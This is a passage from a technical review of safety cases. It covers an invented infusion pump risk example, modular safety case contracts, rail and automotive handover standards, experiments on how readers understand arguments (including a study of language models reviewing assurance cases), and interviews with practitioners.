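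One challenge in Hawkins's insulin pump example is that a hospital may use the pump in an unplanned way. The operational argument in reply contains the claims that a manual defines correct use, that users have been trained, and that somebody independent checks how they use the pump. The manufacturer can write the manual before it sells any pumps, but the training records and audit reports will not exist until the pump is in use. The manufacturer therefore starts an argument that another organisation has to finish, which is possible only if the hospital keeps the records and somebody compares them with the claims.

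An operational argument is also limited to what its author thought to ask of the operator. For example, if the manual does not mention doors, an auditor who checks whether nurses follow it will find nothing wrong with a closed door.

Hawkins wants authors to record the challenges they have answered, because readers gain confidence from seeing that somebody considered them. Too many recorded challenges would hide the main argument, so he suggests showing them in a separate view that readers can switch on. He has demonstrated the method only on his simplified pump, and he leaves more complex examples and trials by independent developers to further work.

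### How a closed door changes the risk

A handover can make a safety argument false even if nobody changes the system. The infusion pump example shows how, using an invented device and invented figures.

Suppose that a pump develops a dangerous fault once in every 10,000 hours of use, and that the alarm always sounds when it does. In the manufacturer's trial, staff on an open ward noticed 99% of alarms and stopped the pump in time. Harm is possible only when they miss one. The hospital then uses the same pump in side rooms with the doors closed, where staff notice 80%. The rate of possible harm is the rate of faults multiplied by the share of alarms that staff miss:

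```
Open ward:          1/10,000 per hour × 0.01 = 1/1,000,000 per hour
Closed side rooms:  1/10,000 per hour × 0.20 = 1/50,000 per hour
```

In closed side rooms, harm becomes possible once per 50,000 hours, twenty times as often as on the open ward, where it is possible once per million hours. Twenty pumps running day and night accumulate about 175,000 hours a year. At these rates, staff would miss a dangerous fault about once in six years on the open ward and three or four times a year in closed side rooms.

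The pump is the same, and its limiter and alarm work as the manufacturer said. The manufacturer could not easily compensate by improving the pump, because dangerous faults would have to become twenty times rarer to bring the figure for the side rooms back to once per million hours. Even if only one pump-hour in 19 takes place in a closed room and the rest on the open ward, the average rate of possible harm doubles.

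The manufacturer's safety case did contain the relevant assumption, that a trained nurse is always within earshot. But it stated this as a fact about hospitals, without asking the hospital to do anything and without saying how much depended on it. A condition of use that exposed the problem would read more like this:

> Use this pump only where staff notice at least 99 in 100 alarms in time to stop the pump. The safety case depends on this figure. Before using the pump in a different kind of room, including a side room with the door closed, test whether staff notice the alarm there. If they notice fewer than 99 in 100, send the alarm to a handset that staff carry and test again, or do not use the pump in that room. Repeat the test after any change to the doors, the staffing or the alarm volume.

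The number matters because a manager could agree that "staff must be able to hear the alarm" after listening at a door once, whereas the longer version requires the hospital to set off some alarms in a side room. If staff notice only 80% of alarms, there is about a 99% chance that they will miss at least one of 20 test alarms. Showing that the hospital meets the condition takes more testing. To be 95% confident that staff notice at least 99% of alarms, the hospital would need about 300 test alarms without a miss. Few wards would do that, so the manufacturer might do better to require the handset from the start.

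### Modules and the contracts that join them

An aircraft has computers, sensors and software from many suppliers, each with its own conditions, and these conditions must be compatible. A modular safety case is divided into parts with stated claims and assumptions, so that different organisations can own different parts.

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, worked out the method for aircraft whose functions share a set of computers. Airlines and air forces want to rearrange or replace those functions, and they would have to reassess a safety case for one fixed arrangement each time. He recommended that module boundaries follow contract boundaries, so that everyone knows who is responsible for what.

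Each module has an interface, which lists everything about it that matters to other modules. Kelly's version has seven items. The first three are the claims the module supports, the evidence it uses and the context it assumes. The fourth lists claims that the module needs but cannot support, so somebody else must argue for them. The last three list the claims, evidence and context that it uses from other modules, each identified by name.

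The logic comes from software engineering, where a programmer specifies what a component relies on and what it guarantees. For the infusion pump, the manufacturer relies on staff noticing 99% of alarms and guarantees that harm is possible at most once per million hours. The guarantee does not hold in closed side rooms, because the hospital has not ensured that staff notice 99% of the alarms there.

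To join two modules, engineers first check whether either one supports a claim that the other needs. They then check that the evidence and context in the two are consistent, and finally that everything one module refers to in the other exists there. Kelly admits that consistency is hard to establish, though easy to demand. For instance, one module may be based on the assumption that two parts of a system fail independently, while a diagram in another shows that they depend on each other. In the hospital, the pump's module may be written for an open ward, while a fire safety module requires closed doors at night. Both are reasonable, and an engineer who reads only one will not notice the conflict.

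If the modules do fit, the engineers record the match in a contract. For the pump, in Kelly's format, it might read:

| Entry | Content for the invented pump |
|---|---|
| Participants | The manufacturer's pump module and the hospital's ward module |
| Claim that the pump module needs | Staff notice at least 99% of alarms in time to stop the pump |
| Claim that the ward module offers | Staff notice at least 99% of alarms, directly on the open ward and by handset in side rooms |
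| Context that both accept | Adults on general wards; approved painkillers; side-room doors closed at night |
| Evidence that both accept | The manufacturer's alarm tests; the hospital's tests in each kind of room |
| Resolved cross-references | The hospital's training argument uses the manufacturer's list of alarm meanings |

The contract also limits the work needed after a change. The hospital can replace the handsets with an extra nurse, and the manufacturer can use a different speaker, without reopening the other's argument, as long as each still meets its obligations under the contract. If the hospital withdraws the handsets without replacing them, the contract shows which claim has lost its support.

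All this depends on people declaring their assumptions. Kelly gives the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, which failed on its first flight in 1996 with navigation software reused from Ariane 4. The software was safe on Ariane 4 because that rocket's flight path stayed within limits that Ariane 5 exceeded. Kelly therefore wants a module's interface to show all the context in the module, however deep in the argument it occurs. This makes the interface long, and suppliers who regard their designs as trade secrets may not want to disclose so much.

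Combining sound modules does not guarantee a sound system. Two programs may each be safe alone but compete for the same memory, and a ward network may mute the pump's speaker even though network and pump both meet their specifications. Kelly addresses such interactions in separate modules. SCSC guidance adds that some properties, such as a system's total response time, are hard to divide among suppliers. If each supplier gets a share of the permitted time, adding up their worst cases gives a pessimistic total, but testing the whole system instead may break the separation between modules.

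A module can also translate between readers who use different standards. Kelly describes a defence safety case that needs claims in the terms of a British military software standard, while the supplier's evidence follows a civil aviation standard. The module linking them sets out the detailed requirements of each standard and the argument that meeting one set supports the other. Later projects could reuse this module if it is well written, although Kelly warns that real translations need longer chains of reasoning than his diagram shows.

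Later work has mostly refined these ideas. The University of York's *Technical Report on the Use of Safety Case Architectures in Managing Interfaces* (2010) recommends planning the modules early in a project to allocate responsibility for each safety requirement while there is still time to deal with gaps. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, work on the same problem at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.

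Handover can also fail because the recipient cannot open the file. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) report in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* that each software tool for drawing safety cases had its own internal version of GSN, so one company's tool might not read another's diagrams. They describe a common format in which an author chooses which parts of a module to expose and records how it joins to others. The format also supports a shared vocabulary, which could help if a manufacturer and a hospital mean different things by "evidence". It had no symbols of its own at the time, and they recommended drawing the argument in GSN and converting it. Several of them had helped to create both GSN and the new format. They also imagine one system inspecting another's assurance case before connecting to it.

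The method has had some industrial use. A group of British avionics engineers tried it in a large case study funded by the Ministry of Defence, had trouble recording the contracts, and modified the approach. Twenty years after Kelly's report, Habli and colleagues wrote that the wider adoption of modular safety cases "remains an open question".

### Handover schemes in rail and cars

Railways and carmakers have written the same idea into their standards. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, provides for safety cases at three levels. A generic product case covers a piece of equipment, such as a sensor that counts the axles of passing trains, wherever it is installed. A generic application case covers a class of uses, such as controlling level crossings with these sensors. A specific application case covers one installation, such as the crossing on a particular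 road. The engineers at that crossing can rely on the generic cases instead of proving again that the sensor counts correctly.

According to a summary in SCSC guidance, the standard requires a safety case to include a section on "safety-related application conditions" (conditions of use) and a part on related safety cases. A sensor's conditions might include a maximum train speed or a minimum distance from other electrical equipment. Engineers who rely on the sensor must show that each condition holds or pass it on as a condition of their own, perhaps to maintenance staff. A condition may pass through several organisations this way, but none may simply drop it.

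The current edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), also supports cross-acceptance, in which one country's railway accepts a safety approval given by another's. This applies to generic products and generic applications, but not to specific applications. Ireland's railway regulator, the CRR, makes a similar distinction in its safety case template. A project may draw on generic cases, but only the application-specific case can support acceptance. Under a similar system in hospitals, a ward could rely on another country's approval of an infusion pump, but would still have to argue that using the pump in its own side rooms is safe.

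The change of edition has made handover more complicated. National standards that conflict with the 2026 edition may remain in force until 31 May 2029. CENELEC also notes that after a system is partially modified, the new part may comply with the current edition and the rest with the previous one. Readers of the safety case then have to know which edition applies to which part.

The equivalent standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers dangers from faults in a vehicle's electronics. When a carmaker commissions a part, the two companies define the interface between them in a Development Interface Agreement, and the safety case for the finished function can combine the carmaker's safety case with the supplier's. Because the supplier knows the customer, it can ask what the vehicle will be like.

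A company that makes a chip for sale to any carmaker cannot ask every future customer about its vehicle, so ISO 26262 allows it to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The company assumes what a vehicle will require of the chip and what will surround it, designs and tests the chip on that basis, and gives its customers a list of the assumptions. The carmaker then compares the list with the real vehicle. If an assumption is false, the carmaker can change the vehicle, ask for a change to the chip, or show that the difference does not affect safety. For example, if the chip's maker assumes that a separate circuit will restart the chip when it freezes, a carmaker who leaves out that circuit invalidates the safety argument.

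Like the chip maker, the infusion pump's manufacturer sells to customers it has never seen, in this case hospitals. Both the rail and car schemes would have required it to pass on the assumption about earshot for the buyer to check. But neither scheme would have provided anyone able to check it, and while a carmaker has engineers who can test an assumption about a circuit, a hospital ward may have nobody whose job is to test one about alarms.

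### Reuse of arguments between organisations

Engineers can also share the structure of an argument without its content by using an argument pattern, which is a template with blanks, for example "{system} is acceptably safe because it controls each of {list of dangers}". The author fills in the blanks and supplies the evidence. In principle, a small manufacturer could reuse a structure that has worked elsewhere, and a regulator who had seen the pattern before would know where to look for weaknesses.

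The University of York still develops patterns. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide a set of patterns for machines that can make decisions without direct human control. Many of these patterns lead to confidence arguments at assurance claim points. The guidance is for safety engineers, system engineers and developers, and reviewers and assessors. Its top-level pattern requires one argument that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and another that it remains safe outside. This would have helped with the pump, because an author following the pattern would have had to say what happens when no nurse is within earshot.

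However, the guidance stops at deployment and does not cover safety work during operation and maintenance. It first appeared in July 2022, and four years later the revised version still describes case studies as planned work.

Habli and colleagues found very few reports of patterns being reused, particularly between organisations. They attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experiences, so companies may be reusing patterns more than the literature suggests. But a manufacturer that wants to borrow a pattern usually cannot find out how it worked for anyone else, or whether a regulator objected to it. Guidance on handover is also incomplete. The SCSC's 2021 guidance listed a paper on assurance cases across the supply chain as still in preparation.

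The lack of published experience matters because a pattern can spread a mistake as easily as a good argument. If other manufacturers used the infusion pump's safety case as a pattern, their own safety cases would also fail to cover a nurse who types in the wrong rate. A manufacturer that discovered the omission could warn the others only if it knew who had used the pattern.

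## Experiments on how readers understand safety arguments

Patterns, modules and conditions of use help only if their readers understand them. GSN's supporters and the SCSC both favour diagrams, but the most relevant comprehension experiments give little support to the idea that diagrams help every reader. Researchers tested readers on security risks, business processes and safety standards rather than safety arguments, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety cases.

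### Safety arguments in words

In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Michael Holloway accepted that GSN almost certainly helps people who like to learn from pictures. He prefers words, and he thought others who do would also find GSN confusing or at least unappealing. He pointed out that lawyers and philosophers, who argue for a living, write almost entirely in prose.

Holloway, who works at NASA, took a small GSN argument about a control system with three hazards and rewrote it in five ways:

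- ordinary prose
- prose that labels each claim, strategy and piece of evidence
- a numbered and indented outline
- two columns of statements and reasons, like a geometry proof at school
- nested brackets, in the style of the programming language LISP.

He did not test these on readers. He thought a fair experiment would be very difficult, and that this probably explained why nobody seemed to have done one. For example, the experimenter would first have to decide whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince readers of something true or to convince them of something false.

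*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) proposed two more text formats, a fully explicit document for assessors with little background and a terser table for experienced ones. It based them on psychological studies of reading, which suggest that people new to a subject learn more when the text spells out every step, while people who know it well can learn more by filling in gaps themselves. The paper did not claim that either format was better.

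If those findings apply to safety cases, no single level of detail will suit both a new hospital manager and a veteran assessor. Missing steps are also riskier in a safety case than in a textbook, because an experienced reader may fill them in with a wrong assumption. For example, a ward manager whose nurses have always worked within earshot of their patients might assume that nurses will be within earshot, without noticing that the infusion pump's safety depends on it.

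Holloway (2023), in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, describes his most developed text notation. It uses a few fixed phrases, and the top of the invented pump argument might look like this:

```
Believing
    Patients are acceptably safe from overdose by the pump
is justified by these premises
    Design limits cap the flow of the drug
    The alarm sounds when the flow departs from the set rate
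    Staff hear the alarm and stop the pump in time
unless
    A nurse types in the wrong rate
```

A nurse could read this notation without learning any symbols. An optional "unless" part introduces defeaters, so an author who uses it has to think about what could make the conclusion false. Holloway knows of at least five organisations that use the notation internally, but he cannot cite their work because it is proprietary. Their use suggests that engineers find the notation practical, but not that readers understand it better than GSN.

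### Tables and diagrams of security risks

A few specialists usually write a security risk assessment, and many managers and developers then have to use it. In *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, Labunets, Massacci and colleagues tested whether such readers understand the risks better from tables or diagrams. They ran one study with 69 students in Italy and Brazil and another with 83 students in Italy. The students read about the security risks of a healthcare or online banking system, in tables or in diagrams made of icons. They then answered questions such as what the worst consequence of a hacker's attack could be.

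Tables worked better than diagrams for simple questions, and in some cases for complex ones too, although a well-known theory predicts that diagrams suit questions about how things are connected. The researchers suggest that a table can also show a simple chain of connections. For example, a reader can follow a single row from a threat to the weakness it exploits and the harm it causes.

The tables had column headings while the icons in the diagrams had no labels, which may have given the tables an unfair advantage. In *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017) therefore added a third format, a plain diagram with a text label on each element. They recruited 61 professionals with an average of nine years' work experience and gave each of them one format. The participants had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions about an online bank.

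The researchers scored precision, the share of a reader's answers that were correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that the reader found. If a question has four correct answers and a reader gives three answers, two of them correct, her precision is 2/3 and her recall is 1/2. Low recall is a particular worry with a safety case because the reader has missed something the author wrote down.

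Tables had the best recall. In precision, tables and labelled diagrams were about equal, with roughly one wrong answer in seven, compared with about three in seven for icons. Harder questions did not change the ranking. Every box in a GSN diagram contains a sentence, so GSN is closer to the labelled diagrams than to the icons. That makes the result less damaging to GSN, but it gives no reason to prefer GSN to a good table.

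Readers may prefer a format that does not help them understand. Labunets and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharafi's group in which people understood software requirements equally well from text and from diagrams. They took considerably longer with the diagrams but preferred them. Grøndahl's group found that 57 IT professionals and students preferred risk diagrams with some text to purely graphical ones. So companies' reports that their engineers like GSN do not show that the engineers understand arguments better with it.

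All of these experiments tested whether readers could find or understand information in a document, but a reviewer also has to think of dangers that the author left out. Stålhane and Sindre came closer to testing this in experiments, also described by Labunets and colleagues, that asked people to identify hazards from descriptions of a system. People found more hazards involving the wrong patient when they read written scenarios than when they saw simple diagrams of the same scenarios. When Stålhane and Sindre compared written scenarios with diagrams of the messages between parts of a system, the text was better for finding hazards from users' behaviour, and the diagrams were better for finding hazards inside the system. A written account of a nurse setting up the infusion pump might therefore help a reviewer think of the nurse entering the wrong rate, while a diagram of the alarm circuit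 might help them notice an electrical fault.

### Trained and untrained readers

In *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012) asked whether readers need training to benefit from diagrams. Their 196 participants came from universities in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia, and only some had formal training in describing business processes. The trained students represented business analysts, and the others represented ordinary staff. Participants read descriptions of business processes as flowcharts and as numbered written steps.

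The written steps improved both groups' understanding, but the flowcharts significantly improved only the trained group's. Neither format was significantly better overall, and using both often gave better results. This suggests that a GSN diagram in a safety case could suit an assessor who reads such diagrams every week but do little for a nurse or hospital executive who has never seen one. The company could train these readers or add a written version, which it would have to keep consistent with the diagram.

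de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, came closer to the subject by using real safety standards, one for aircraft software and one for railway software. Sixteen students in Madrid each read a two-page excerpt from one standard and a diagram of an excerpt from the other. In each task they had to identify 11 requirements.

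The average score, which combined precision and recall, was 17% higher with diagrams, but with only 16 students the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096, where the usual threshold is 0.05). Seven of the students disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand. Text seemed to work better for information about when a requirement applies. This matters for handover because conditions of use are this kind of information, so authors should probably write them in words even if the rest of the argument is a diagram.

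### Do reviewers find the same faults?

The closest study of real safety arguments, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. The team chose cases that readers could analyse without expert knowledge of the subject. Two of the researchers read the cases separately, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and then compared notes.

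| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Different faults in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of bulleted text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European air traffic as one system | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

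The two reviewers found 45 different faults, only eight of which both noticed. They later agreed that one of Reviewer A's three objections to the waste case was mistaken. The count for the first case exaggerates their disagreement, because that case repeats the same weak inference many times. Reviewer A marked it a few times and then ignored it, while Reviewer B marked it every time. But they also disagreed about which phrases in that case were misleading. Each found two, with none in common. Reviewer A had more experience with logic and noticed more types of fault there. The study was not designed to measure agreement, and two people are too few to show how much reviewers usually differ.

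The two reviewers did agree about a problem in the third case, which argues that European airspace is safe because each region is safe. It doesn't consider what happens when a controller passes an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. Neither reviewer needed to be an air traffic expert to see this gap.

Both reviewers found the waste case the most convincing, and it was the only one they read as text. Holloway, who took part in the study, later mentioned this in his defence of prose. The result shows that a safety case can be clear without diagrams, but different people wrote the three cases about different subjects, so the format may have had little effect on the reviewers' judgment.

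Greenwell and colleagues also compiled a list of 33 fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. They left out wishful thinking because nobody is likely to write it openly in a safety argument. The list includes the omission of key evidence, which is the main danger when an author is biased. A reader who knows this fallacy still has to work out what evidence is missing.

### Putting a number on confidence

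When reviewers disagree about an argument, one option is to calculate how much confidence it deserves. Typically, an analyst rates the evidence, and a formula combines the ratings into a score for the top claim. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such methods. They reproduced the inventors' own examples for ten of them, then looked for cases where the results made no sense, and found such cases for nine.

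One method of calculating confidence that a system is safe uses, as an input, the confidence that engineers have identified all the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered this input from 99.9% to 0.1%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A pump manufacturer who had almost certainly missed some hazards could therefore still use the method to claim high confidence that the pump was safe.

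For another method, they built an argument about 21 hazards. The score for overall safety was 0.801 out of 1 when all the evidence was fairly good. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that gave it almost no support, the score fell only to 0.765. When they then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079. An author could therefore change the result just by grouping the hazards differently.

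These examples show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they do. A method could give better results than unaided judgement on average, but Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone relies on such a method to approve a system. They suggest first checking that different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results. Passing this check is necessary but not enough, since a method that always gives "medium confidence" would pass.

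Cyra and Górski, who invented one method, ran an experiment with 31 master's students. When students judged the same step of an argument twice, their answers typically differed by between 0.6 and 1 point on a five-point scale. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same answers to adjust the method and to test it. The experiment also suggests that some of the disagreement between reviewers may come from each reviewer's own inconsistency.

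### Language models as reviewers

Manual review is slow and needs expensive experts, which is why Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, proposed using software to help find faulty reasoning. In November 2025, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested language models as reviewers of assurance cases. They used four criteria from the GSN standard:

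- whether a reader can identify the claims and trace each one to its evidence
- whether the structure is correct, with no circular arguments or unsupported claims
- whether the argument is complete and unambiguous enough to understand
- whether the evidence and reasoning are strong enough to survive criticism, including any defeaters.

Four models reviewed four assurance cases, with five repetitions of each task and three ways of giving instructions, for a total of 960 reviews. The researchers had no expert reviews for comparison, so two of them agreed on guidelines and one scored every review for how informative, accurate and useful it was. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

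| Model | Basic instructions | Step-by-step instructions | Steps and an example review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |

DeepSeek-R1 did best on average. Its reviews were useful for finding structural errors, scoring 1.9 with steps and an example, but they scored a weaker 2.8 to 3.0 on the other criteria. The models also rated the assurance cases themselves, and their ratings agreed no better than chance.

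One of the cases was for a real type of infusion pump that delivers painkillers. It included a claim that the danger of overdose had been dealt with, but gave no supporting argument or evidence. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this gap and suggested adding test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but wrongly objected to another claim with the same label, which did have evidence. All the models missed some unsupported claims. They also criticised references to documents that the researchers had not given them, as human readers at another organisation might.

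The results are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable than these four from 2024 and early 2025. The lack of a proper comparison would remain a problem even with newer models. A usefulness score records one researcher's opinion of a review without measuring how many of the important faults the model found.

*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) describes some smaller trials. Bloomfield asked two models to suggest defeaters for claims from an engineering project, and they identified many of the same risks. Neither found the defeater he thought most important, though they did find its general type. He also used the overlap between their lists to estimate how many defeaters existed in total, as ecologists estimate fish populations by tagging and recapturing fish. If the lists are independent, a small overlap means that many defeaters remain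 undiscovered. He got about 70, compared with about 40 on the combined list, but warned that the figure was not meaningful. Models trained on similar data are likely to miss the same things, which would make the estimate too low. Human reviewers with the same training might have this problem too.

In another trial, Bloomfield had a model translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form and back into English. The meaning stayed the same for 249 claims and changed or was lost for the other 36. The model often dropped details and qualifications, which in a safety case can include conditions of use.

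### Reading a long case under time pressure

The documents in these experiments were much shorter than the ones regulators read. De la Vara's students read two pages at a time, and the largest argument in the language model study had 76 elements. Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

In the comprehension experiments, researchers selected the relevant material and told readers what to look for, whereas a regulator who cannot read an entire safety case has to decide what to skip. Yu and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Kelly, warn that reviewers who have to extract an argument from hundreds of pages may check its presentation instead of its reasoning. A format that helps someone answer 12 questions in 40 minutes may not prevent that problem.

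Unlike the participants, regulators can also question the company, visit the site and compare the case with others they have seen. But they have other cases waiting, and a company may be losing money until they decide. Bloomfield asks whether inspectors have enough time to do a credible job, and why he once preferred the "worse" of two safety reports. He notes a lack of studies of how people and organisations actually carry out reviews.

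A more realistic experiment would give working regulators a full safety case and a few days to review it. Half of them would get a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing hazard, and the researchers would record which pages each regulator read and what they asked the company. The researchers would also count how many regulators accepted the flawed version and how many rejected the sound one, to compare the two kinds of error that Holloway described. A company would have to release a complete safety case, and a regulatory agency would have to spare enough inspectors to review it.

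## Interviews and surveys of people who write and review safety cases

Researchers have interviewed or surveyed engineers and assessors about safety cases several times. The answers are good evidence of what people use safety cases for and what they worry readers will do with them, but weak evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, because most respondents write, assess or work closely with them.

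### What companies want from a safety case

Stålhane and Myklebust (2023), in *The many faces of safety cases*, interviewed 35 risk experts from 17 companies and other organisations, mostly in Norway and Sweden. They held one group interview with each organisation. Thirteen of the 17 groups said that a safety case helps people communicate, either within the company or with its customers and users.

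All ten companies that explained why they made safety cases said they needed to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations. Stålhane and Myklebust write that a safety case is often a way to clear the company of blame, which gives its author a role like that of the company's lawyer. One company claimed that a safety case proves nothing and only describes how the engineers worked.

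This is close to what Thompson and Taylor complained about in the offshore industry, and far from Lord Cullen's idea that a company should first convince itself that its operations are safe. But the researchers counted only the reasons people happened to mention, so the seven companies that gave none may have had the same reason or a better one.

Eleven companies wanted to write the safety case before the safety plan, which sets out a project's safety work, and five wanted the plan first. For the invented infusion pump, engineers who start with the safety case write down the claim that staff hear the alarm, ask what would support it, and add a ward trial to the plan. Engineers who start with the plan list the work that the customer's safety requirements call for, and later record in the safety case that they did it. If the customer never mentioned side rooms, these engineers have less reason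 to think of testing the alarm there.

Thirteen companies wanted to start the safety case as early as possible, but only three worked on it continuously while developing the system.

Companies that have not yet adopted safety cases may expect a great deal of them. In *Automotive Safety Case*, Törner and Öhman (2008) studied people at three vehicle makers who would have a stake in a safety case. This was three years before the first edition of ISO 26262 made safety cases common in the industry. They collected 18 reasons for introducing safety cases and 21 possible uses, including communication and system development. The study also raised questions about the skills and extra work that safety cases would require.

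Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, studied how people at a Swedish truck maker would use security cases, which argue that a vehicle is protected against attack. Twelve employees spent 45 minutes thinking of roles in the company and what a person in each role would do with a security case. Ten security experts then picked the five uses they thought most valuable, and the researchers interviewed one suitable person about each. The interviewees included a senior lawyer, an assessor of functional safety and the owner of a vehicle component.

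The researchers held this workshop because their first panels consisted of technical leaders, who might not know what the rest of the company needed. The lawyer's place among the five suggests they were right to widen the search. But security experts did the ranking, so a use that mattered only to mechanics or drivers had little chance of ranking highly.

### Writers and assessors value different things

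*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) has the best comparison by role, although it draws on interviews with only nine people. They worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft, and had six to 25 years' experience. Two were assessors at a US federal agency that certifies products. The table gives views from four of the five roles, leaving out the one researcher in industry.

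| Role | What they valued or recommended |
|---|---|
| Two software developers | Both said that writing a safety case makes a team think about safety more rigorously. One wanted people who are not software developers to discuss it. |
| Two safety analysts | One found that writing the argument down exposes assumptions that lack evidence. The other traced everything from the first concept to the test reports. |
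| Two government assessors | One said that a safety case explains a design to somebody who knows nothing about it. The other liked diagrams for an overview, but also wanted a defensible argument with evidence to match. |
| Two university researchers | One valued safety cases for new products that no regulation covers yet. The other thought that writing them should drive design decisions. |

The developers mostly described a benefit of writing a safety case, while the assessors mostly described a benefit of receiving one. An organisation that receives another's safety case gets only the second benefit. For example, a hospital that receives the pump's safety case can read the engineers' reasoning, but it hasn't worked through the same questions for its own wards.

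The designers can miss the first benefit too, if somebody else writes the safety case. Stålhane and Myklebust describe specialist safety departments that have to get information out of a project, and ask whether the people who already have the information should write the document. They consider it crucial that people in the technical disciplines own the content.

One of the assessors also described how a structured argument helps the agency communicate with the manufacturer. The agency can point to the step it objects to, and the manufacturer can see more easily what the agency wants. This is a practical advantage over a set of test reports, and it requires only that both sides work from the same outline of the argument, even if they disagree about what the safety case is for.

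After the interviews, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate each benefit from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). Better communication and more rigorous thinking both averaged 3.86, help with new kinds of system averaged 3.71, and ease of engaging with the diagrams came last at 3.14. These averages are possible only if seven people rated each benefit, so the gap between 3.86 and 3.71 amounts to one person rating one point differently. The lower rating for diagrams is slightly stronger evidence, and it fits the comprehension experiments, which found no general advantage for diagrams over text. Five of the nine participants recommended adding text and tables to the diagrams. One analyst used GSN sparingly, with text explaining why each diagram was there.

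The participants also named seven kinds of difficulty. They rated large safety cases as the worst, because people get lost in them, especially when they are diagrams. They ranked keeping the safety case up to date as the software changes second, and the skill needed to write a convincing argument third. Several participants found the symbols easy to read, so newcomers may feel able to judge an argument long before they can construct one.

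Some participants raised Leveson's objection themselves. They thought it dangerous to give manufacturers so much freedom in what they argue, because a manufacturer may overlook or omit something. These participants use safety cases and generally like them, but they share a worry that Leveson's critics have played down.

In Cheng and colleagues' study, two researchers sorted the answers into themes, and a third applied the same themes without seeing their results. The team dropped any theme on which agreement was too low. The remaining themes are probably not one researcher's invention, but this procedure can also discard an unusual view that only one assessor held.

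### Showing numbers and doubts to outsiders

Interviews published in 2024 looked more closely at what practitioners fear from their readers. Three researchers asked 19 people with experience of real assurance cases how they decide how much confidence a case deserves, and grouped the answers by theme. All 19 relied on review, and 12 looked for defeaters. Comparing the case with a checklist was also common.

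Fourteen of the 19 practitioners used the results of confidence assessments to communicate with other people, while only six used them to support a decision about deployment. Most of them therefore have to consider how readers will interpret an assessment.

Thirteen disliked numerical methods. Some feared that outsiders would trust a number too much, and some that they would have trouble defending it to a regulator. Both fears are easy to understand from an example. Three of the companies in Stålhane and Myklebust's study had started to require a probability for each claim and argument, expressing how strongly people believe it. One way to combine such figures is Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of adding up degrees of belief in which part of the belief can stay undecided. Suppose that one test of the infusion pump gives 0.8 support to the claim that the alarm works and leaves 0.2 undecided,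 and that a second gives 0.7 and leaves 0.3 undecided. If the tests are independent and neither gives any support to the opposite claim, the calculation is simple:

```
Combined support = 1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.94
```

If the engineers ran both tests in the same quiet laboratory, the tests share a weakness and 0.94 is too high. A hospital manager who sees only the final figure cannot know this. A regulator may ask where the 0.8 came from, and the engineer may have to admit choosing it because it seemed about right.

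The practitioners' distrust agrees with Graydon and Holloway's finding that these quantitative methods can give absurd results. It isn't independent proof that the methods are bad, because people also resist methods for more mundane reasons. The 19 practitioners complained of extra work, poor guidance and results that were open to interpretation. A reviewer's verbal judgement can be just as subjective as a number, but outsiders are less likely to mistake it for a measurement, which is probably a good reason to prefer it in a document that will be shared.

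Practitioners also feared that readers who did not know the method would see a list of defeaters, or recorded doubts, and criticise the system unduly. For example, if one pump manufacturer lists 40 defeaters with its answers to them and another lists none, an experienced assessor would probably trust the first more, but a hospital buyer might conclude that the first pump has 40 problems.

Hawkins expects readers to gain confidence when they see that the author considered challenges, but these practitioners expect some readers to lose confidence. Both could be right, for different readers. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving assessors and hospital buyers the same safety case, with and without its answered defeaters. Until then, a cautious company has a motive to keep the doubts in an internal version, where the outside reviewers who could use them most may never see them.

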